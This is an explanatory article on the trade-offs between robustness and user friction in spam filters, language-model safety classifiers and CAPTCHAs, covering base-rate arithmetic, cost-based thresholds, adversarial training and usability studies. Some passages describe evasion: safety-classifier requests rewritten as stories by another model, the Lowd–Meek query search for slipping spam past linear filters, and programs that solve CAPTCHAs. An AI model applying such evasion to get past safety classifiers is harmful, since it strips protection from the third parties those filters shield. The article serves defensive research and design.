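# Trade-offs between robustness and user friction in adversarial classifiers and content filters

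## How a filter decides and what its mistakes cost

A content filter is a program that examines messages, uploads, visits or requests and decides which to let through. Email providers filter out spam. Websites keep bots away with CAPTCHAs, automated tests meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Social platforms screen posts, and companies that run large language models screen what users ask and what the models answer. Engineers call a classifier adversarial when some of the people it screens are trying to get past it. Every filter makes two kinds of mistakes: it stops legitimate users, and it lets harmful material through. An operator who makes a filter harder to evade usually makes it stop, slow or question more people who did nothing wrong. Friction is the lost time, failed attempts, refusals, lost privacy or loss of service that those people put up with.

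### Scores, thresholds and error rates

If a service receives one million requests a day and ten of them seek help with something seriously harmful, the base rate, or the share of traffic that is harmful, is 0.001%. A classifier scores each request on how likely it is to belong to a class, in this case misuse. The operator chooses a threshold, and the filter acts on every request that scores above it.

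A harmful request that scores above the threshold is a true positive, and one that scores below it is a false negative, or miss. A legitimate request that scores above the threshold is a false positive, or false alarm, and one that scores below it is a true negative. The detection rate, often called recall, is the share of harmful requests that the filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that it flags.

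Suppose ten of a million requests are harmful, and a filter has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. It catches nine of the harmful requests and also flags about 500 of the 999,990 legitimate ones. Precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, is 9 out of 509, or under 2%. The flag rate, the share of all traffic that the filter flags, is about 0.05%, and nearly all of those flags are mistakes. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here because this filter decides 99.95% of cases correctly, while one that never flagged anything would score 99.999%.

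Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. The table gives invented but plausible figures for the same classifier at three settings.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.005% | 6 | 50 | 11% |
| Middle | 90% | 0.05% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| Low | 100% | 1% | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a filter's detection rate against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. The curve runs from the corner where the filter flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. A filter that flagged at random would trace the straight diagonal between them, and a better classifier bends the curve up and to the left. Changing the threshold only moves the filter along its curve, so an operator who wants to catch more misuse at the same false positive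 rate needs a better classifier or more information. The plot doesn't show the base rate, so readers can't determine precision from the plot alone.

Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, describe a shift of this kind in a small safety classifier for Polish text. Their first version flagged too much crime-related text, so they corrected the threshold for that category. On 3,000 randomly chosen user prompts, their percentages work out to a drop in false flags from 36 to 19 and in correct flags from 74 to 66, which raised precision from 67% to 78%. On a separate set of 520 toxic prompts, almost all about crime, recall dropped from 70% to 56%. They attribute the whole difference to the threshold, but it can't be the only cause, because the area under the ROC curve on the toxic set also fell, from 0.974 to 0.959, and moving a threshold doesn't change that area. Still, the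 results moved in the direction the theory predicts, with fewer false alarms and a good deal more missed material.

### Why most flags are false when misuse is rare

Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate. Bayes' theorem then gives

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is tiny too. People tend to overlook this, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) introduces it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

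Axelsson studied software that watches a computer system's logs for break-ins. He imagined a small installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of them hostile. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the one security officer on duty would see about 100 false alarms and two real ones, so only about 2% of alarms would be true. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be true. At that rate, lowering detection from 100% to a more realistic 70% only reduces the share of true alarms from 66% to 58%. The false alarm rate therefore limits the system's usefulness far more than the detection rate does. Similarly, perfect detection would raise the precision of the request filter above from 1.8%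 to 2.0%, while a tenfold cut in false positives would raise it to 15%.

Axelsson says his intrusion figures are assumptions, and his model treats all intrusions as one kind. He found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships. From these he concluded that most operators would have lost faith in a device if half its alarms were false. His arithmetic, however, requires only a low base rate. When a filter blocks automatically, with no security officer reviewing its alarms, each false alarm directly affects a user.

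The base rate also explains why precision measured on a test set can mislead. On a test set that is half harmful, the example filter would reach a precision of 99.9%. For this reason, *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), also calculates precision at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on another Polish classifier, makes the same point with test sets that are 44% and 100% harmful. A detector that flags a great deal scores well on those sets but has low precision on real traffic, and both results are correct for the data they were measured on. On the 3,000 prompts that Wróbel and colleagues drew from real use, four other safety classifiers had precisions between 8% and 32%, even though human reviewers judged each classifier by its own definition of harm. A few percent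 of those prompts were harmful, which is thousands of times the base rate in the worked example.

### The cost rule

A filter with low precision can still be worth using. Whether 500 false alarms are too many depends on how much harm the nine caught requests would have done. Decision theory turns this into a rule. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the rule in general form, and *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives it step by step.

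Let p be the probability that a given request is harmful, c_FP the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the request is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Letting it through is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × c_FN. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

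and solving for p gives

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If missing a harmful request is as bad as blocking an innocent one, the filter should block a request once the probability that it is harmful reaches 50%. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01%, and the best policy is to refuse many requests that are almost certainly innocent.

In the table, moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches one more harmful request and adds 9,500 false alarms, so each extra flagged request has about a 0.0105% probability of being harmful. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, that probability is just above the cut-off, and the low threshold is narrowly the best choice. At a ratio of 1,000 the middle threshold is best, and below 150 the high one is. The choice depends on the probability of harm among the extra requests flagged,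 which is much lower than the average precision of all flags.

The rule works only if the classifier's score is a true probability, and often it isn't. Developers commonly train on data with a far higher share of harmful examples than real traffic. Elkan proves a formula for adjusting a probability to a new base rate. If a classifier trained on half-harmful data gives a request a 99% chance of being harmful, the corrected figure at a base rate of 0.001% is about 0.1%. For classifiers that produce poor probabilities but still rank cases in the right order, Ling and Sheng describe a simpler method, which is to try many thresholds on held-out data and keep the one with the lowest total cost. They also point out that costs and base rates are interchangeable in the rule, so doubling the share of harmful cases has the same effect as doubling the cost of a miss.

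### Why the costs are disputed

Nobody can look up the cost of a false negative, c_FN, because the worst misuse is rare, a filter's operator may never learn what happened after a miss, and an attacker whom the filter stops may find the same help elsewhere. The cost of a false positive varies too, from a moment's irritation to a lost account. Even in banking, where most of the costs are in money, the threshold varies from case to case. In Elkan's illustration, approving a fraudulent card payment costs the bank the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the amount. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 in customer annoyance. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 4%, but a $20 payment only above about 34%.

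Developers of language models seldom state how they weight false alarms against missed attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the weights used in Google DeepMind's work on classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. To choose a threshold, the researchers gave the false positive rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and the rate of missed attacks a weight of 5. Because these weights apply to rates and attacks are rare, they imply that one missed attack is much worse than one false alarm. How much worse depends on the base rate. If 1 in 100,000 requests is an attack, a miss is about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, but if 1 in 1,000 is an attack, it is only about 100 times as bad.

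Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of only 2 to false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a well-known breach worked, and they consider it acceptable to misclassify some of these. The classifier they selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of the harmless security ones, so security staff and students face almost ten times as many false alarms as other programmers. An average false positive rate does not show this difference or how errors accumulate over time. At a rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 legitimate requests a year would have a 39% chance of at least one false flag if errors were random. In practice, errors fall repeatedly on people whose ordinary work looks suspicious.

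The party that sets the threshold rarely bears all the harm from either kind of error. A bank that is liable for fraud pays for the fraud it misses, but the customer has to deal with a wrongly declined card. When a language model helps an attacker, the victims are mostly third parties who never used the service. Their losses affect the provider through liability, regulation or bad publicity, and users' losses affect it when users leave. A threshold that makes sense for the provider can therefore be too high or too low for everyone else. False positives can also weaken protection. Wróbel and colleagues kept false positives low partly because they expected annoyed users to switch safety features off.

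### The forms that friction takes

What a false positive costs depends on what the filter does with a flagged request:

- **Delay:** the filter holds a message, payment or page back while it checks.
- **Puzzle:** the user has to pass a test before going on.
- **Refusal:** the service declines the request or removes the post.
- **Weaker service:** the user gets a less capable model, a lower usage limit or a smaller audience.
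- **Identity check:** the service asks for a phone number, a document or proof of employment.
- **Lost privacy:** the operator reads, stores or shares what the user wrote, often for everyone and not only for those whom the filter flags.

A milder response lowers c_FP, so under the cost rule the operator should use it on more people. Suppose a refusal costs one unit, a miss costs 10,000 and a puzzle costs a fiftieth of a unit. If the puzzle stopped attackers as reliably as a refusal does, the cut-off would fall to 0.0002%. That is below the base rate in the worked example, so the operator should show the puzzle to everyone it knows nothing more about. A puzzle that stops only some attackers would have a higher cut-off. Even so, mild friction is easily extended to many people, and its total burden can exceed that of a few refusals.

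### Attackers and ordinary noise

The discussion so far assumes that harmful requests don't change in response to the filter. That is true of ordinary noise, such as spelling mistakes, slang and blurred photographs, which causes errors that a developer can measure once and train against. For example, when Wróbel and colleagues altered their test texts with 15 kinds of change to letters, accents, capitals and spacing, the recall of their smaller model fell from 81% to 62%. An attacker, however, watches which attempts the filter stops, changes the next one and keeps whatever gets through. Axelsson expected this of intruders, because a vendor cannot sell detection rules widely and also keep them secret. The classifier that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 9% of plainly worded attack requests, but 42% when another language model rewrote such requests as part of a story. The threshold and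 the harmless traffic had not changed, so the detection rate on an ROC curve holds only for the attacks that the testers tried.

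## Why adapting attackers push false alarms up

Attackers who learn what a filter looks for can make harmful requests look more ordinary. The scores of these requests then drop into the same range as those of many legitimate requests. The operator can either let more harmful requests through or lower the threshold and flag more legitimate users.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier's scores for legitimate requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for harmful requests follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. With the threshold at 2, the filter flags 2.3% of legitimate requests and catches 84% of harmful ones. Attackers then reword their requests so that each scores 1 lower. The mean harmful score falls to 2, and the filter catches only 50% of harmful requests. To catch 84% again, the operator has to lower the threshold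 to 1, where the filter flags 15.9% of legitimate requests, seven times as many as before.

On a service with one million requests a day, ten of them harmful, the lower threshold adds about 136,000 false alarms a day and catches three or four more harmful requests. Under the cost rule, that is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 40,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If an operator's best threshold was 2 before the attack, the operator should lower it only to 1.75, which leaves both error rates higher than before. If attackers could lower their scores by 2.5, the best threshold would rise to 3.25, because harmful and legitimate requests would have such similar scores that it would be best to flag almost nothing. False alarms therefore rise when the operator tries to keep detection high with a classifier that has become worse at telling the two groups apart.

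The operator can avoid this increase in false positives by adding a better feature. Suppose a signal from each account's history scores harmful requests 2.24 higher on average than benign ones, again with a standard deviation of 1. If this signal is independent of the first and attackers can't alter it, the best weighted combination separates the groups by √(2² + 2.24²) = 3, just as the original score did. A weaker signal, with a separation of only 1, would still cut the false positive rate at 84% detection from 15.9% to 10.8%.

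| Situation | Threshold | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before attackers adapt | 2 | 2.3% | 84% |
| Attackers lower their scores by 1 | 2 | 2.3% | 50% |
| The operator restores detection | 1 | 15.9% | 84% |
| The operator follows the cost rule | 1.75 | 4.0% | 60% |
| The operator adds the stronger signal | 2 (combined score) | 2.3% | 84% |

How long the benefit lasts depends on what it costs attackers to fake the new signal as well.

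### The price of a disguise

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game in which both sides can incur losses. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which weights each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The simulated spammer gained 20 units for every spam message that got through and lost one unit for every word added, so it was worth adding up to 20 innocent-looking words. The spammer knew the filter's weights and added the fewest words needed to bring the total below the threshold.

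On a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounted for the padding. For each incoming message, it identified the spam messages that a spammer would have turned into this one and counted their probabilities towards the message being spam. The new filter missed 93 spam messages, and false positives fell from two to none.

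Recovering the lost detection added many false alarms in the worked example but none here. The new filter raised the spam scores of messages that looked like disguised spam and lowered the scores of those that looked like undisguised spam, which a spammer who knew the filter would rarely have sent, rather than lowering its threshold for all messages. A change of two false positives is tiny, and the result depends on the filter knowing the spammer's costs and method exactly. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the new one still missed 164. Dalvi and colleagues also let both sides keep adapting in the word-adding version, and the game never settled. Padding words stopped counting as signs of legitimate mail once spammers used them and counted again once spammers stopped, so the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

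A real spammer usually doesn't know the filter's weights. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how many test messages a spammer needs to evade the filter without them. Their attacker has one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can send others to a test account to see which arrive. The attacker wants a message that passes with as few changes as possible from the ideal sales pitch. Starting from the message that passes, the attacker undoes its differences from the ideal pitch one at a time, then tries to replace two differences with one, and keeps each version that still gets through. Lowd and Meek prove that this search ends with at most twice the minimum number of changes if every change is equally bad for the spammer and the classifier is linear, meaning that it adds up a weight for each feature, as naive Bayes does. The number of queries grows only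 polynomially with the number of features, so the search stays feasible for large vocabularies.

The tests used two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with thresholds set so that each filter flagged 10% of legitimate mail. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the attacker needed a median of 261,000 queries against the naive Bayes filter and 119,000 against the other. With lists of 1,000 words, the medians were between 9,000 and 25,000. Even with such strict thresholds, the median disguise that got spam through changed between 10 and 34 words, depending on the filter and the word list. These figures leave out the 16% of runs against naive Bayes, and 28% against the other filter, in which the attacker never found a word that made a difference.

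Lowd and Meek assumed a filter that never changes and an attacker who can send unlimited queries. At one query a second, 261,000 queries take three days. A cap of 100 messages a day would stretch that to about seven years for a single account, but an attacker can open more accounts, and the cap would also block legitimate newsletters. An attacker could also need fewer queries, since Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse and expected that knowledge of spam would reduce the number considerably. Lowd's research page describes later work that found some non-linear classifiers vulnerable to similar attacks.

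### When legitimate people have to adapt too

In both of these models, only the attacker changes anything. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) consider decisions such as school admissions, where everyone has a reason to look better to the classifier. Their opening example is the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school. If a school used it to choose pupils, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

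In their game, an institution publishes a classifier, and each person then changes their features if acceptance is worth more to them than the change costs. The institution wants to judge people by their original features, so it has to predict how they will change them. For costs like the price of books, it should raise the threshold by the largest change people would pay for. If a school wants families who own at least 100 books, and any family would buy up to 50 more to get a place, the school should require 150. Only families who started with at least 100 would then reach the threshold.

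Hardt and colleagues tested the approach on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian recommendation site, half of them spam. They assumed that spammers can easily add words but find it hard to give up a link, which is often the point of the message. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when the spammers adapted only a little and the assumptions about difficulty were partly wrong. However, they proved that without restrictions on how difficult each change can be, it is computationally hard to find even a good approximation to the best classifier. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to finding solutions that are only better than those close to them.

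The school's solution works, but a family with 100 books, which the school wanted all along, now has to buy 50 more. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this cost. If c(x, x′) is what it costs a person to change their features from x to x′, then

social burden = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ that the classifier accepts | the person is legitimate ]

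Social burden is the average amount of effort or money that legitimate people would have to spend to be sure of acceptance, whether or not they decide to spend it. Milli and colleagues prove that if an institution becomes more accurate than it would be with the rule that ignores gaming, the social burden must also rise. The institution can gain accuracy only by raising its threshold for acceptance, and meeting a higher threshold never takes less effort or money. The proof assumes that people who look less qualified must spend more to reach the threshold. It also assumes that the institution's information is fixed, so it doesn't cover adding a new feature that is hard to fake.

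Raising the bar against gaming also burdens some groups more than others. People who write in a second language make more grammatical errors, however careful or honest they are, so they start further from a bar that treats errors as a warning sign. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. If each extra point takes everyone the same effort, raising the bar adds more to the burden on these Black borrowers. The gap widens further if the group that starts further behind also needs more effort for each point. Milli and colleagues recommend that institutions set the bar between the one that ignores gaming and the one that maximises accuracy, and suggest raising it gradually because people take time to learn how to game a new rule.

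### Training a classifier on attacks

Developers can also change the classifier itself. In adversarial training, they search for the most damaging change an attacker could make to each training example and then train the classifier to get the changed example right. With θ for the classifier's parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label and L for the loss, a measure of how wrong the classifier is, the aim is

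min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. In image research, it usually contains all changes too small for a person to notice. The inner search slows training because the developer has to repeat it as the classifier changes.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that this kind of robustness can conflict with accuracy on unaltered inputs. In a spam-filter version of their abstract model, each message has one strong feature, such as the sender's record, which points to the right class 95% of the time, and thousands of weak features, such as single words, each of which only slightly favours one class. The average of the weak features classifies more than 99% of unaltered messages correctly, but an attacker who shifts each of them a little can make the average point to the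 wrong class almost every time. A classifier that uses only the sender's record is right 95% of the time, with or without an attacker.

The conflict comes from messages with a bad sender record and friendly words. Some are legitimate messages from senders whose record is misleading, and others are spam that an attacker has padded to have identical features. A bad record occurs in 5% of legitimate messages and 95% of spam, which is 19 times as often. Tsipras and colleagues let the attacker alter both classes and show that a classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs can be right on at most 19% of altered ones, while one with 96% accuracy can reach at most 76%. If only spammers disguise their messages, the same arithmetic limits the detection rate for disguised spam to 19 times the false positive rate. A filter that flags 1% of legitimate mail can catch at most 19% of disguised spam,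 and it has to flag 5% to catch 95%. If the sender record were right 99% of the time, the filter could catch 99% of disguised spam with a false positive rate of 1%, so a better feature eases this limit too.

Zhang and colleagues turned the conflict into a training method called TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). They split a classifier's error under attack into two parts. Natural error covers inputs that it gets wrong even when nobody has altered them. Boundary error covers inputs that it gets right but that lie so close to the boundary between classes that a permitted change would flip the decision. TRADES has a term for each:

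min over θ of E[ L(x, y; θ) + β × max over x′ of KL(p(x′) ‖ p(x)) ]

The first term is the ordinary training loss. In the second, x′ is a permitted alteration of x, p gives the classifier's probabilities for the possible labels, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much those probabilities change when x is replaced by x′. The developer chooses β, and a larger value pushes the boundary away from the training examples but usually lowers ordinary accuracy. Unlike moving the threshold, changing β alters the scores themselves and so produces a different ROC curve.

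### Whether accuracy has to suffer

Yang and colleagues dispute that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is built into common image tasks. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), they measured the distances between images of different classes in four datasets and found them much larger than the changes attackers are allowed to make in standard tests. A boundary halfway between the classes would therefore be both accurate and robust, and they prove that such a classifier exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but argues that this doesn't mean a developer can learn one that is both accurate and robust from training data.

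Extra unlabelled data can help, because the second term of TRADES doesn't use the correct label. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a version that uses such data in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). An ordinary classifier first predicts labels for the unlabelled examples, and the developer then trains the robust classifier on both these and the labelled examples. In its review of earlier work, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) credits extra unlabelled data with improving the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

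Adversarial training still causes a large loss of accuracy in practice. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers from 2018 to 2024 with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The adversarially trained models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the benchmark. The largest group, 98 models for classifying small photographs from the ten-class CIFAR-10 set, lost 7.6 points on average and still classified only 53% of images correctly under attack. Only two of the 186 models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. For half of the models, Bunzel used a related design's accuracy for the comparison, and including only exact matches narrows the range to between 4 and 14 points. He also took the ordinary models' results from published sources, so differences in training data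 and methods account for some of the gap.

Some classifiers can improve in both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack because their developers haven't yet reached the best available combination of the two. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), doubling the weight on unaltered images in training raised a small network's ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.1% to 92.8%, and its accuracy under the strongest attack from 43.5% to 44.9%. In a larger network, the same change raised ordinary accuracy from 94.2% to 94.6% but lowered accuracy under attack from 48.3% to 46.6%.

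Theory from the same year supports neither extreme. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting with unlimited data, adversarial training leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged in some cases and lowers it by a fixed amount in others. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites Nakkiran's argument that accuracy falls because the classifiers are too simple for the task. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes the loss to shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but stop doing so when conditions change. It recommends using features that help to cause the outcome.

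The reassuring side of this debate applies less to content filters. Yang and colleagues' argument requires a gap between the classes, but a security student and a criminal can type the same question word for word. A filter can't tell them apart from the text alone, however much data the developer has. Even with images, more data helps only up to a point. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which accuracy under attack levelled off near 90% on CIFAR-10, partly because some of the altered images fooled people too. The image tests also allow only tiny changes, while someone evading a text filter can rewrite the whole request. However, the losses Bunzel measured are spread over many classes of image, so they don't translate into false positive rates for a filter.

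### What visible decisions give away

In Lowd and Meek's attack, the sender must learn the filter's decision on every query. The attack needed many queries because a plain yes or no reveals little. If a linear filter also displayed its exact total, the attacker could add one word at a time and calculate each word's weight. Covering the dictionary would then take about 23,000 messages, compared with a median of 261,000 queries in the attack. A rejection notice that names the offending link or phrase could save the attacker most of that work.

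The same information helps legitimate users. Someone who knows that a filter blocked their message, and roughly why, can remove a link, rephrase a question, or appeal. If the operator hides the decision, for example by silently dropping the message, a false positive that the user could have fixed in a minute by rewording can lead to a missed job offer. Hiding decisions therefore makes false positives more harmful, so under the cost rule an operator who does it should flag fewer people.

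Keeping a classifier secret may not work for long either. Hardt and colleagues point out that information about a classifier can leak and that outsiders can often learn it from the outcomes. A spammer can open an account with the email provider and check whether test messages arrive. An ordinary sender can't see the recipient's inbox, so silent blocking can leave the legitimate sender knowing less than the spammer. People who want to game a system also share what they learn. Milli and colleagues cite self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to exchange advice on gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

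An attacker usually needs many answers from the filter, while a legitimate user may need only one. An operator can therefore explain an account's first few blocked messages in full, then give less detail or answer more slowly as the number grows. This disadvantages people whose ordinary work the filter keeps misjudging, because their many blocked messages make their accounts look like an attacker's.

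## What CAPTCHAs cost people and how well they stop machines

Most filters classify what a visitor sends, but a CAPTCHA gives the visitor a task and uses the answer to classify them as a person or a program. A person who fails is a false positive, and a program that passes is a false negative. Even people who pass have to spend time on the task, so a CAPTCHA causes friction for everyone who sees it.

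### A test built on an unsolved problem

In 1999 the website Slashdot asked readers to vote for the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT then wrote one too. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues used this poll in *CAPTCHA* (2003) to show why a site might need a test that people can pass and programs can't.

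"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" proposed building the test on a problem that AI researchers agree is still unsolved, such as reading distorted words. It requires that at least a share α of people pass with a probability above β, and that any program that passes with a probability above η can be used to solve the underlying problem. The test therefore either keeps programs out or leads to an advance in AI.

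The designer must assume that attackers know exactly how the test works, apart from the random choices behind each puzzle. The test must also generate new puzzles and their answers, which rules out many hard problems. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that many researchers expected AI to solve all such problems eventually. They thought a site could then switch to another problem, because a CAPTCHA only has to hold while someone is answering it, whereas encryption may have to protect a secret for years.

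A site can widen the gap between the pass rates of people and programs by giving each visitor several puzzles. If people pass a single puzzle 90% of the time and programs 10%, requiring two passes out of three lets in 97% of people and 3% of programs. The number of puzzles needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the single-puzzle pass rates, so halving that gap makes the test about four times as long.

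### From distorted text to the checkbox

Early CAPTCHAs, such as the one von Ahn and colleagues designed for Yahoo, showed a distorted word. Some later versions drew lines across the letters or made them move. By 2014 programs could read distorted text with more than 99% accuracy, but the extra distortion still made the text harder for people to read. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues showed each text puzzle to three people and checked whether their answers matched. Agreement, ignoring differences in capitalization, was 93% on simple puzzles but only 73% on those with partly hidden letters.

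reCAPTCHA, a service that Google bought in 2009, began moving from text to pictures in 2012. Visitors now had to pick out the squares of a grid that showed, for example, traffic lights. In 2014 Google put a checkbox in front of the pictures. When someone ticks it, Google's software examines signals such as cookies, browser settings and mouse movements, and shows the picture grid only to visitors who look suspicious. Picture puzzles took people longer than text, but the checkbox reduced the work to one click for most of them.

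Neither the checkbox nor the picture puzzles kept programs out for long. *Understanding reCAPTCHAv2 via a Large-Scale Live User Study* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2025) describes a 2016 attack that passed the checkbox every time and solved 71% of the picture puzzles. A program from 2020 solved 85% of them.

### How long people take

Searles and colleagues paid 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to solve ten CAPTCHAs each. Half knew the study was about CAPTCHAs, and the rest thought they were testing account-creation forms. A follow-up study of people who gave up brought the totals to 1,400 participants who finished and 14,000 solved CAPTCHAs. The table combines easy and hard versions of the same CAPTCHA type and adds results from earlier papers on programs that solve them.

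| Type | People: average time | People: accuracy | Programs: time | Programs: accuracy | Date of program results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 s | 71–85% | 1.4 s | 100% | 2016 |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% | 2020 (time), 2013 (accuracy) |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% | 2020 |
| hCaptcha pictures | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% | 2021 |
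| Geetest slider | 28–30 s | unknown | 5.3 s | 96% | 2019 |
| Arkose rotation and selection games | 18–42 s | unknown | unknown | unknown | none |

People who thought they were creating accounts took 27% longer on average. Solving time rose by 0.09 seconds per year of age, which adds about four seconds between the ages of 20 and 65. These averages leave out the 50 slowest times for each CAPTCHA type. Searles and colleagues believe those people had probably switched to another task, but some may have been struggling with the puzzle.

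In the follow-up, 174 of the 574 people who started (30%) gave up. Among those creating accounts, 38% quit, compared with 21% of those who knew the study's purpose. Searles and colleagues describe the account group as 120% more likely to quit, but that figure comes from comparing the number of people who quit in each group, 120 and 54. The account group's quit rate was about 76% higher. Every group had to solve CAPTCHAs, and some people may have left because the forms were tedious, so the results don't show how many customers a shop would lose by adding a CAPTCHA.

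The slider accounted for 46 of the 174 departures, and simple text for nine. Yet people who finished the main study rated the slider among the more enjoyable types, possibly because those who disliked it most had already left.

The table compares people and programs that didn't take the same tests, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that programs beat people almost everywhere. Each program was tested on the puzzles of its own time, and the time and accuracy for text come from different programs. The human accuracy figures also measure different things. For the checkbox, accuracy is the share of people who didn't have to go on to a picture puzzle. For text, it is how often people agreed with one another, with a difference in capital letters counted as a disagreement. The comparison is fairest for picture puzzles, and on reCAPTCHA's the program led by only four percentage points.

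### A year of live use

The 2025 study tested reCAPTCHA v2, the version with the checkbox, on a working website. For 13 months, people who created accounts or recovered passwords at a computing school of the University of California, Irvine had to pass it. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik collected 9,141 solving times, nearly all from 3,625 identified people, and told the participants about the study only afterwards.

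On average, the checkbox alone took 1.85 seconds and a checkbox followed by pictures took 10.3 seconds. The average over all sessions was 3.53 seconds. Google doesn't tell site owners which visitors saw pictures, so the researchers used its overall count and assigned the fastest 80% of times to the checkbox.

Everyone had to log in to the university's network first, so the researchers were confident that all the visitors were human. Google's software still sent 20% of sessions on to a picture puzzle, even on its easiest setting, which is a 20% false positive rate if the checkbox is treated as a classifier. Most of those false positives delayed people by about eight seconds, and only 19 of 9,538 sessions ended in failure. People passed 93% of the picture puzzles, compared with 81% in the 2023 study and 85% for the program from 2020.

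The researchers then asked 800 participants for their opinions, and 108 replied. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, the checkbox scored between 76 and 79 (good) and the pictures scored 59 (OK). About 41% of those who had seen the pictures found them annoying or very annoying, compared with about 10% for the checkbox. Most participants were young students with fast connections, and the researchers removed 28 sessions that lasted over a minute, so the general public probably has a harder time.

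Searles, Prapty and Tsudik conclude that reCAPTCHA v2 has an immense cost, offers practically no security and should be retired. Their own measurements support the findings on time and annoyance, but their security claim relies on attacks that others had published years earlier. The site's login blocked outside bots, so the experiment couldn't show how many reCAPTCHA would have stopped.

### The worldwide totals

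The researchers estimate that people have spent 819 million hours on 512 billion reCAPTCHA sessions, unpaid work worth $6.1 billion at $7.50 an hour. They start with the 100 million daily users reported on a 2010 Google page, count one session per user per day and hold that number constant for 14 years. They use an average of 9.8 seconds per text puzzle for the first five years and their own average of 3.53 seconds for the next nine. About 61% of the hours therefore come from the old text puzzles, although the researchers attribute the whole total to reCAPTCHA v2 in the paper's introduction.

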